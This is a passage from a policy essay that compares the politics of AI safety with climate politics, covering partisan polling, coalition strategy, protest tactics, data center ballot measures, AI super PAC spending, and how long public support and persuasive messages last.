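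Trump's remarks are a decent natural test of party cues, because there is good reason to expect Republicans to follow him. In "Does Party Trump Ideology?" (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump held a liberal position on a policy and others that he held a conservative one, and support shifted toward whichever position they were told he held. If Republicans followed him here too, their worry should have dropped within weeks.

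AI doesn't seem to have become a party issue. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, found that 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, close to the 80 percent of Democrats who did. Trump's job approval among Republicans was 77 percent, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure. In the summer, 58 percent had said the government was doing too little, and in October 61 percent wanted more regulation. The two questions differ, but a large fall in support for regulation would probably have shown.

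The test is weaker than it looks because none of these pollsters asked Republicans the same question just before and just after the remarks. The 29 percent who called the risks very serious a week after the first remark could be a drop or the same level as earlier in the year. Republicans were also hearing Abbott and some of their own legislators say other things, and those who wanted to adopt Trump's opinion would have had trouble telling what it was. Within three weeks he had announced a federal task force on AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave America far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

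All the polls here were taken before the November remarks. If Republican support for rules rises over the winter, that would also be evidence that party cues shape opinion, though it would be hard to separate their effect from that of AI developments in the meantime.

Calling AI fears a Democratic hoax may also have made Democrats more afraid, since Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that people can polarize by rejecting the other side's leaders. Democrats gave the more worried answers in every September and October poll in the table, but they had been moving in that direction since 2021.

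### How far AI has polarized

AI is much less polarized than climate. The widest partisan gap in the table is 28 points, compared with the 55-point gap Pew found on climate in 2022. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, compared worries about pollution from several industries that emit a lot of greenhouse gas. The parties were closest on AI, at 13 points apart.

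Personal experience with AI also still matters more than party. In the Navigator survey, 58 percent of people who rarely or never use AI were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 26 percent of frequent users. That gap of 32 points is larger than the 12-point gap between the parties. In Annenberg's summer figures, non-users and heavy users were 25 points apart on whether AI would be bad for the country, while Democrats and Republicans were 5 points apart. On climate, by contrast, party is one of the best predictors of a person's opinion.

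Neither party has a consistent lead with voters on AI yet. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans. In mid-September the Times/Siena poll had Republicans ahead by 42 to 40, as Rothschild (2026) noted in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, and AI was the only issue on which they led. Two weeks later Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42 to 29, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also put them well ahead. The hoax remarks might explain those leads. But in an AP-NORC poll from the same fortnight, which let people say they trusted neither party, 39 percent did so, and the parties were two points apart.

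A smaller series of YouGov polls is a warning sign for people worried about extinction. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives said they were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Pew's climate question showed the same pattern after 2013, when one side's figure rose and the other's stayed flat. YouGov's figures are split by ideology rather than party, and some conservatives are Democrats, but nothing else in the AI polls looks as much like climate. Fear of extinction may polarize before support for safety rules does. Quinnipiac University found 86 percent support for independent safety standards in September, a level that requires many Republicans.

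Opinions on AI could also still change. Annenberg surveyed the same people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their answers was 0.55 for data centers and 0.64 for AI's effect on the country, where 1 would mean that nobody's position had changed relative to everyone else's. Careless answering explains some of the change, but many people evidently hadn't made up their minds, and a clear, repeated cue from either party could settle their views.

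The best evidence of polarization would be Republican support for AI regulation falling from a majority to below half on an unchanged poll question while Democratic support grew. Before that happened, pollsters could look for Tesler's pattern by checking whether the Republicans who follow the news most closely have become less worried about AI than those who don't. In Congress, the sign would be votes that split by party even on AI safety bills that would require little. Politicians had little reason to pick a side in December 2025, when only 7 percent of Americans put AI among the government's top five priorities, but by October 2026 that share had risen to 21 percent.

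## Whether wide alliances and confrontational protest helped

Leicht expects the other members of a wide alliance to bargain away the rules that safety advocates care about most. Climate campaigners have bargained with allies for decades, with mixed results. In the United States, environmental groups worked mainly with large companies in 2009 and 2010 and failed to pass a climate bill. In 2022 a looser alliance that included unions and young protesters won the Inflation Reduction Act, but a new Congress repealed much of it three years later.

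### A climate bill written with business

In January 2007 four environmental groups and ten companies, including General Electric, Duke Energy and BP America, formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Carmakers and more oil companies joined later. The members agreed to support a national cap on emissions with tradable permits. The companies expected limits sooner or later and wanted to help write them. The environmental groups wanted the companies to bring in Republican votes, which a bill would need because Democrats from states with fossil fuel reserves reliably vote against carbon limits (*The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*, Harvard Magazine, 2013).

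The bill that the House passed in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, reflected this bargain. It would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020, but initially given away about 85 percent of the permits, many of them to electricity companies. Some environmentalists had thought USCAP's plan far too generous. When the blogger Joe Romm attacked it, David Hawkins of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a USCAP member, replied in NRDC's *Climate, Congress, and USCAP* that Romm's job was to say what he thought, while NRDC's was to get a law through the existing Congress.

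Eight House Republicans voted for the bill. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican helping to draft the Senate version, withdrew in April 2010, and Senate Democratic leaders gave up that July without holding a vote. By then BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar had left USCAP. Several other members had stayed in trade associations that were fighting the bill, so their money went to both sides.

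The best-known account of the failure, *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013), compares the bill with the health insurance law that the same Congress passed in March 2010. Health reformers made deals with industry too, but they also had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that organised in the states. Climate groups put most of their effort into negotiating the bill and advertising for general public support. When conservative activists began threatening Republicans with primary challenges, hardly anyone was organising voters on the other side. Skocpol wanted the next bill to return the money from permits to households as a dividend, which would give ordinary people something to defend.

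Leaders of two USCAP members, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, complained that President Obama had doomed the bill by taking up health care first, according to the Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013). The article itself blames the bill's drafters for hiding the carbon price from the public. Skocpol thought more leadership from Obama probably wouldn't have made much difference, according to Legal Planet's *The future of climate politics (Pt. 1)* (2013). A hostile reply in Grist agreed that environmentalists had made serious mistakes, but mostly not the ones Skocpol named. Pooley, in *Why the climate bill failed*, thought the story was more complicated than Skocpol's version. Pooley had written a book about the bill before joining the Environmental Defense Fund, which by then had restructured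 its climate work.

Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* raises the objection to Skocpol that I think is hardest to answer.

One failed bill can't show which strategy works. The bill would have passed without the Senate filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, and people would now be praising USCAP's strategy. But the bargain depended on companies bringing in Republican votes, and they brought in eight in the House and none in the Senate, so Skocpol seems to be right on that narrower point.

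In These Times' *Giant Green Steps* reports that Bill McKibben, who founded the climate group 350.org, told Grist's readers that the outcome might have been different if the Washington groups had had a real grassroots movement to turn to. In *Beyond baby steps*, McKibben also doubted that the bill was worth much. He argued that partial reform helps in health care because some people get insurance, but that after so much delay a small carbon price would no longer do enough. The law professor Eric Biber replied that small steps still count. AI campaigners have the same disagreement over audit laws.

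### Jobs and factories in the 2022 law

In November 2018 the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, to demand a Green New Deal. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won her seat, joined the protesters. Three months later she and Senator Ed Markey introduced a resolution that combined deep emissions cuts with a guaranteed job, health care and housing. It attracted environmental justice groups, which represent people who live near polluting sites, and some unions, but unions whose members built pipelines or worked in power plants were wary.

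The name "Green New Deal" became associated with Democrats within months. Abel Gustafson and colleagues found that 64 percent of Republican voters liked the idea in December 2018, when few people had heard of it, and 44 percent did by April 2019. Joe Biden avoided the name but adopted much of the content. A task force that included Ocasio-Cortez and Sunrise's director worked on his 2020 climate plan, which grew from $1.7 trillion over ten years to $2 trillion over four. The pandemic recession had also made large spending plans easier to propose, so the activists can't take credit for the whole increase.

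The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 set aside about $370 billion for energy and climate. The Senate could not have passed it without Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who had shot a copy of the cap-and-trade bill with a rifle in a 2010 advertisement. Manchin had already blocked a programme to reward utilities for switching to clean power and penalise those that didn't. He also got new oil and gas leasing written into the law. Congress dropped the Civilian Climate Corps, the jobs programme that Sunrise had wanted most.

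The table shows what some of the allies got and what remained after Trump's tax law of July 2025.

| Ally | Promise in 2022 | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar companies | Tax credits until at least 2032 | Projects had to start by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 |
| Carmakers | Up to $7,500 for people who bought electric cars assembled in North America | Ended in September 2025 |
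| Battery and solar factories | A tax credit for each item made in the United States | Mostly survived, with tighter rules on Chinese suppliers |
| Unions | Full credits only for projects that paid standard local wages and trained apprentices | The rule survived, but fewer projects qualify for credits |
| Environmental justice groups | $3 billion in grants for polluted neighbourhoods | The administration cancelled many grants, and Congress took back unspent money |
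| Nuclear, geothermal and carbon capture companies | Tax credits | Mostly survived |

Many supporters had expected the spending to protect the law. By several counts, roughly four fifths of the new investment that companies had announced was in Republican-held districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. That July, only two House Republicans voted against the final bill that cut the credits, so nearly all the signers voted for it.

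The spending softened the repeal. Republican senators from Iowa and Alaska removed a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects, and developers got an extra year to start building. But ending the other credits saved roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years, which the party wanted for tax cuts, and anyone who held out would have had to defy Trump. A new factory gives its owner a reason to defend the law, but it gives voters one only if they know the law paid for it. In a 2023 Washington Post poll, about seven in ten Americans had heard little or nothing about the law.

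The health law in Skocpol's comparison lasted better. When Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017, millions of people knew they could lose their insurance, and the attempt failed in the Senate by one vote. But the 2025 tax law cut deeply into Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans, so visible benefits protect a law only partly.

### What disruptive protest did for moderate groups

The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's most confrontational groups have on its moderate ones. Residents who petition for a lower speed limit may look reasonable next to neighbours who have dug up the road, but they may also be blamed for the damage.

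In "Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions" (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of another group that varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

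The experiments made the two groups very easy to tell apart, since participants had just read a description of each. They also measured support for the moderate group, which differs from support for the cause as a whole. Confrontation can damage support for the cause. In "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people who read about extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, became less supportive of the movement behind them.

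Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied a real protest in "Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations" (2024). In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for several days. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and it tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

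That is about 37 more people in the sample, and the study had no comparison group that hadn't heard the news. A United Nations climate summit also fell in the same fortnight. The link between awareness and support makes the protest a more likely cause than the summit, but people who followed the news closely that week would have learned about both. Most of the researchers also worked for Social Change Lab, which advises protest movements. The finding is still useful because it goes against the common fear that a hated group reduces support for its moderate allies.

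Insulate Britain, which blocked the same motorway in autumn 2021, was even less popular. YouGov found that opposition to its actions rose from 59 percent in September to 72 percent in October. Yet its demand that the government insulate Britain's homes was popular before the blockades and stayed popular. Newspapers wrote more about insulation during the protests.

A year later the government promised another £6 billion for energy efficiency. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime and gas prices had soared, which explains the promise much better than the blockades do. The clearest official response to the protests was to punish and restrict them. Courts jailed nine protesters for breaking an injunction, and Parliament created new offences for people who lock themselves to things or disrupt major roads.

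All these British groups were nonviolent. The best evidence on violence comes from the American civil rights era. In "Agenda Seeding" (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared counties near protests with similar counties further away. Nonviolent protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote nearby by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, which Wasow thinks was enough to decide that year's election. In the online experiments, radical tactics helped moderate groups even when they included violence, but participants only read a paragraph about the violence, which is very different from living near it.

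### The Senate vote on state AI laws

The tax bill that cut the climate credits also carried a ban on state AI laws. The House version of May 2025 would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI rules. By the end of June Senator Ted Cruz was offering a five-year version, tied to federal money for broadband, with exceptions for laws on child safety and artists' likenesses.

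Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated the exceptions with Cruz. Tennessee's country music industry had won a state law against AI copies of singers' voices the year before. Blackburn then decided the exceptions were too weak and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. It passed 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis voted against it.

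A wide alliance had built opposition to the ban before the vote. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress against it. Parents' groups, musicians, unions and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also opposed it, and AI safety groups lobbied alongside them. The Senate was less united than the vote suggests, because once Blackburn had changed sides the ban was going to fail and nobody gained by defending it. Removing the ban also cost the Treasury almost nothing, whereas keeping the climate credits would have cost a great deal, which probably explains much of the difference between the two outcomes.

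The public arguments were about children, artists and states' rights, and hardly ever about extinction. But the result mattered a lot to people worried about catastrophe, because the states kept the power to pass laws addressing it. California passed one that September, New York followed in December, and Illinois added outside audits in July 2026. The wide alliance protected that power, and small groups of experts and legislators then used it. Each strategy depended on the other, which neither Leicht nor McCoy puts at the centre of his argument.

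### One demand from left and right

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as they had the 2023 statement. So did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one of the pope's advisers on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. None of the heads of the leading labs signed this one.

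This alliance kept extinction on its agenda but listed it last. The statement's introduction gives people's reasons for concern, starting with economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and ending with "even potential human extinction". Signatories had to agree only on the demand, not on the reason for it. PauseAI US has the same arrangement for its members. Signatories also didn't have to do anything afterwards, so the statement is little evidence of whether Bannon and Rice could agree on the text of a law. It had no direct legal effect, and Sanders and Casar proposed their ban only after the Hugging Face incident.

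### Data centers on the ballot

Local opposition to data centers has produced the largest concrete results. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and sided against data centers in 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter.

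Local residents proposed more than half of the measures, and 77 percent of voters rejected data center development, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Mahoney traces the campaign partly to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI. An organiser canvassing in northern Florida said that people nearly always brought up utility bills and data centers. Another organiser, in Texas, told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that rural voters saw the state closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers.

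The Democrat Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium and beat Greg Abbott, the Texas governor, even though he had told the state's regulator six weeks before the vote to stop issuing permits. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure is probably too high, because people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and far fewer had put AI among the government's top priorities a month earlier.

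Someone who fears superintelligence could welcome all this because training the largest models takes enormous amounts of computing power, though that wasn't the voters' reason. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. But Hinojosa's moratorium would last only until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Construction could then resume, with no new rule about what companies may train inside the buildings. Companies can also build elsewhere. Extinction risk was never on this alliance's agenda, so its members didn't trade it away to get the other things they asked for and are now getting.

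### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their investors funded two rival networks of super PACs in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Much of that went into one primary. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, the New York Democrat who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First supplied most of it, and Bores still lost. The networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

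Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. White (2026) explains in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that super PACs often do this to reward friends, and that it also makes their win rates look impressive. Among close races, the industry spent the most on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. Stan reported that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, while White counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

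Some of the donors seem to have concluded the spending was a mistake. By October, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was retreating from his family's $50 million pledge to Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

The safety side can't claim much of the credit. Public First's network helped to unseat a Republican in Colorado, but it also spent $960,000 to help a Republican through an Alabama primary, and he lost in November. Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year, with or without its help. Public First is also the closest thing AI safety has to USCAP, since advocates are relying on a company, Anthropic, that wants to help write the rules. Anthropic may be a more reliable partner than BP was, but its interests could change. The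 climate groups had little to fall back on when their partners left.

### Threats and attacks

AI protest also has confrontational groups, and one of them, Stop AI, has already had to respond to alleged violence by a co-founder. WIRED reported that on 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after hearing that he had expressed interest in harming employees. Stop AI said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds, and had renounced nonviolence. It expelled him, told the police and warned the security teams of the big AI companies. He disappeared, and was still missing the following April.

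His colleagues seem to have connected this to his fear about AI. One organiser described him as having carried "the weight of the world on his shoulders", as quoted in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. PauseAI US stressed that it was a separate organisation. Its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, and it rejects protest signs that show blood. Its leader, Holly Elmore, says she threw out Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law in protests, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors.

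In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over two years. In one he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). On Stop AI's forum he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after he was told it would.

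Both groups and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, said that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can make people more extreme. One of Stop AI's leaders argued that nonviolent organising gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

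Two cases can't settle that. The groups clearly tried to keep violent people out, and the man accused of the April attack had found the warnings persuasive, so both sides have a point. The harm to moderates is easier to see. Elmore was on her way to a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking about the attack. A moderate group gains from a radical one only if people can tell them apart, and the names "Pause AI" and "Stop AI" sound alike.

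Later protests were mostly disruptive rather than violent. In August police arrested 13 students after a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). In September, according to Wilkins (2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*), protesters wrecked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn data centers. Gliha and Freeman (2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*) found that local officials were receiving threats over planned data centers. Talk of extinction is rare in the fight over data centers, so doom framing can't be the only thing that pushes people towards threats.

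That same month, Altman and Amodei both called for AI development to slow down (Huo 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Protesters had marched through San Francisco in July to demand something similar, but the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation came after the march, and either is more likely to have prompted the two CEOs' calls.

The violence doesn't seem to have turned the public against regulation, since majorities of both parties still wanted more rules in October. But nobody surveyed the same people just before and just after the April attack, as Ostarek and colleagues did around the motorway protest, so a small loss of support for PauseAI or its allies could have gone unnoticed.

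## What kept public support for climate action

Majorities in both American parties wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, but pollsters have asked about it for only a few years, so nobody knows whether that support will last. The climate polls go back to 1989 and cover four recessions and six presidents, which is long enough to see whether support lasts.

### The record since 1989

In 2011, 25 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026). By 2017 the figure was 45 percent, and it has stayed near or above 40 percent since, through a pandemic, a surge in prices and two changes of president.

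Researchers at Yale and George Mason University ask whether global warming is happening. The share who said yes fell from 71 percent in November 2008 to 57 percent in January 2010, then rose to 76 percent in September 2021. It was 72 percent in November 2025, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a summary by NCSE, a group that defends science teaching. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues reported 68 percent for April 2026 in *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). Each poll has a margin of error of three points, so the latest drop may be noise, but the fall from the 2021 peak probably isn't.

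| Question | Low point after 2008 | Highest since | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening (Yale and George Mason) | 57%, January 2010 | 76%, September 2021 | 68% |
| Worry about it a great deal (Gallup) | 25%, 2011 | 46%, 2020 | 44% |
| Human pollution is the main cause (Gallup) | 50%, 2010 | 68%, 2017 | 64% |
| Hear about it in the media at least monthly (Yale and George Mason) | Not asked before 2015 | 57%, 2021–22 | 39% |

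Democrats and independents account for the whole recovery. The share of Democrats who worried a great deal averaged 49 percent between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 69 percent since 2017. Over the same periods, the average rose from 29 to 45 percent among independents and fell from 15 to 11 percent among Republicans. This year's 6 percent is the lowest ever for Republicans.

Concern rose abroad too. Pew found that the median share of people who called climate change a major threat to their country was 56 percent across 23 countries in 2013 and 67 percent across 26 countries in 2018, though the lists of countries differed.

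In 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes, and 89 percent wanted their government to do more. Saying yes to an interviewer commits no one to paying, but in a linked American test the people who said yes gave 43 percent more to a climate charity. On average, people guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots would pay. The average guess was too low in every country, according to Our World in Data.

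Correcting people's underestimates of how many others would pay for climate action probably helps a little. People who expected more of others were also more willing to pay themselves, by about half a point for each extra point they expected. If the expectation caused the willingness, correcting the whole 26-point error would persuade another 12 people in 100, but much of the link may exist only because generous people assume that others are generous. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 3,653 people in 11 countries. They told some of them how many of their fellow citizens believe that humans are changing the climate, which people in every country had underestimated. Believers became at most slightly more willing to voice their opinion, and no other outcome changed. That experiment told people only what others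 believe, though. In "Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change", Peter Andre and colleagues told a large sample of Americans how many of their compatriots try to fight global warming or think people should, and donations of real money to a climate charity rose modestly.

Americans have never given climate change as much priority as their support for action would suggest. When Gallup asks them to name the country's most important problem, usually only a few percent name the environment or the climate. In the April 2026 survey, Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 58 percent of registered voters preferred a candidate who supports action on warming, but 59 percent said a candidate's position on renewable energy wouldn't decide their vote. Only 2 percent were taking part in a campaign to persuade officials to act. Fewer than a third of Americans discuss the subject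 with family and friends even occasionally.

### Why opinion fell and recovered

Belief in warming fell during the worst recession in decades, perhaps because people who fear for their jobs stop caring about distant problems. Aton (2020), in *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, reports that Gallup found more Americans prioritizing economic growth than the environment for the first time in 25 years. By 2010 nearly half thought global warming was exaggerated, up 15 points from 2007.

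Studies that followed individuals through the recession cast doubt on this explanation. Aton describes one that questioned the same 1,000 or so people in 2008 and 2011. Those who suffered most from the recession, or lived where unemployment had risen and house prices had fallen, didn't turn away from the issue more than others did. Support for climate policy fell among people whose own member of Congress had voted against the environment. Researchers who followed New Zealanders through the same recession also found that changes in people's finances couldn't account for the drop in concern. The conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh also told listeners in 2010 that unemployment had nothing to do with it, but he claimed that people had learned warming was a hoax.

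Brulle found in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* that both the economy and party leaders mattered. But that analysis used national totals, and the recession coincided with the Republicans' change of position, which makes their effects hard to separate. The pandemic brought another downturn, but this time Republican leaders had no new position for their voters to adopt. Unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April 2020, the month Aton asked whether scepticism would soar again. Scepticism didn't soar. Gallup's figure stayed above 40 percent, and Yale's reached its record the next year.

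Party leaders can't fully explain the decline either, because belief in climate change also fell in Britain, where the leaders of all the main parties still backed climate action. The share of Britons who thought the climate was changing dropped from 91 percent in 2005 to 78 percent in 2010. By then, hackers had published the emails of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, the Copenhagen summit had failed, and the country had just had an unusually cold winter, any of which could have caused the drop.

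The American recovery may be partly a reaction to the campaigners' opponents. Political scientists call opinion thermostatic when the public wants more of a policy as the government does less, and less as it does more. Worry about warming was fairly low under Barack Obama and higher in Donald Trump's first term. It dipped to 39 percent in 2023, after Joe Biden's climate law, and rose again after Trump returned. Gallup suggests that the reversal of climate policy may explain this year's rise. In another Gallup result from the spring, reported by UPI, a record 63 percent said the government does too little for the environment. The pattern has exceptions, such as 2004, when George W. Bush was doing little about warming and only 26 percent worried a great deal. But if the pattern broadly holds, some of the support that campaigners credit to themselves would shrink after a victory.

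News coverage seems to affect how much people think about climate change more than their opinions about it. As media coverage fell between 2021–22 and 2026, the share of Americans who heard about global warming at least once a month from people they knew fell from 25 to 17 percent, but two thirds were still at least somewhat worried. Brulle found that coverage mattered but mostly followed politicians' actions and the state of the economy.

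Weather has a small effect on public concern, if any. Brulle's data, which ended in 2010, showed none. A later analysis with data through 2013 found an effect, but it used only 52 quarterly figures and the researchers called their conclusions tentative. Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points in 2012, 2016 and 2017, years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter. A warm winter persuades people more easily than a cold one dissuades them. This year, 68 percent of those who'd had a warm winter attributed it to human-caused climate change.

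Low prices haven't kept solar and wind from becoming a party issue, though cheaper clean energy is optimists' favorite explanation for continued public support. The cost of solar power fell by more than 80 percent in the 2010s. But Canary Media, a clean energy news site, reports Pew figures in which Republican support for oil and gas rose from 35 percent in 2020 to 67 percent in 2025, and Democrats moved a little in the same direction. Low prices are still a good argument for clean energy. *UC study* (2022), from the University of Cincinnati, describes an experiment in which cost savings persuaded both Republicans and Democrats better than benefits for the climate or the economy did.

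### How long a message lasts

Most message tests measure opinion minutes after people read the message. In the few that measure it again later, much of the effect has usually gone.

*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) reports a four-round experiment, with 2,898 Americans taking part in the final round. The researchers randomly assigned what each person read about climate change. Science reporting made beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, even among Republicans, but both gains faded over the following rounds. Sceptical opinion articles could also cancel the gains, while news stories about the parties' disputes over climate did not.

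In another experiment, described in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, factual information raised belief in ongoing warming by five or six points but did not change support for policy. Six months later, nearly all the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Action for the Climate Emergency's *Do clean energy messages produce lasting attitudinal change?* reports a similar result for short videos on clean energy and local jobs. The videos shifted attitudes at first, particularly among moderates, but a month later the effect remained only among people who had started out neutral.

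Suppose an advertisement persuades 8 people in 100, and the effect fades by half every two weeks. (These numbers are invented.) After ten weeks, only one person in 400 is still persuaded. A group that buys the advertisement in late August for a vote in early November has wasted nearly all of its money, unless it keeps repeating the message.

Repetition seems to help. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading claim before they see it. In one version, people read the warning again ten days later. Boosters that helped people remember the warning made its protection last longer. But repetition probably has a limit, since the consensus messages in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* worked best on people who hadn't heard them before.

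One recent result is much more encouraging. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a 2026 study of people who don't read news, measured opinion 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after the launch of several advertising campaigns. Two of three sets of climate advertisements had clear effects throughout, and a badly worded question probably spoiled the results for the third. In one set, the odds that someone held an accurate belief about the speed of climate change were 2.25 times as high in the targeted group as in the comparison group. If half of the comparison group had the right answer, about 69 percent of the targeted group would have had it. These were quasi-experiments, in which groups can differ for reasons other than the treatment, and the days are counted from the launch of each campaign, not from when people last saw an advertisement.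 Still, it's reasonable to think that the effects of advertisements last longer among people who rarely hear anything else on the subject.

Personal contact can also have lasting effects. In *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, Dutch university students took a six-week course and met climate organisers. Three months later, they still had a stronger belief that people can achieve change together than students who hadn't taken the course. They also signed more petitions and lobbied more politicians straight after the course, but these increases seem to have been temporary.

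### Deadlines that pass

Campaigners like dates because a deadline gives people a reason to act now. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that holding warming to 1.5 degrees would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030. Headline writers turned this into a warning that the world had twelve years to avert catastrophe. Three months later Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said her generation feared that the world would end in twelve years. Her opponents have quoted the remark ever since, although she said she hadn't meant it literally.

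Scientists had described damage that grows with every bit of warming, with separate thresholds for coral reefs and ice sheets. But people came to see the 1.5 degree target as a single cliff edge, as *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 degrees, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. Governments judge the target by a long-term average, so one hot year doesn't break it. "Every fraction of a degree matters" is more accurate than the old slogan about 1.5 degrees, but by then it sounded like a consolation. The movement also had little to say about living with the warming that was coming, because for years it had treated adaptation as surrender. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992 and didn't change his mind until about 2008.

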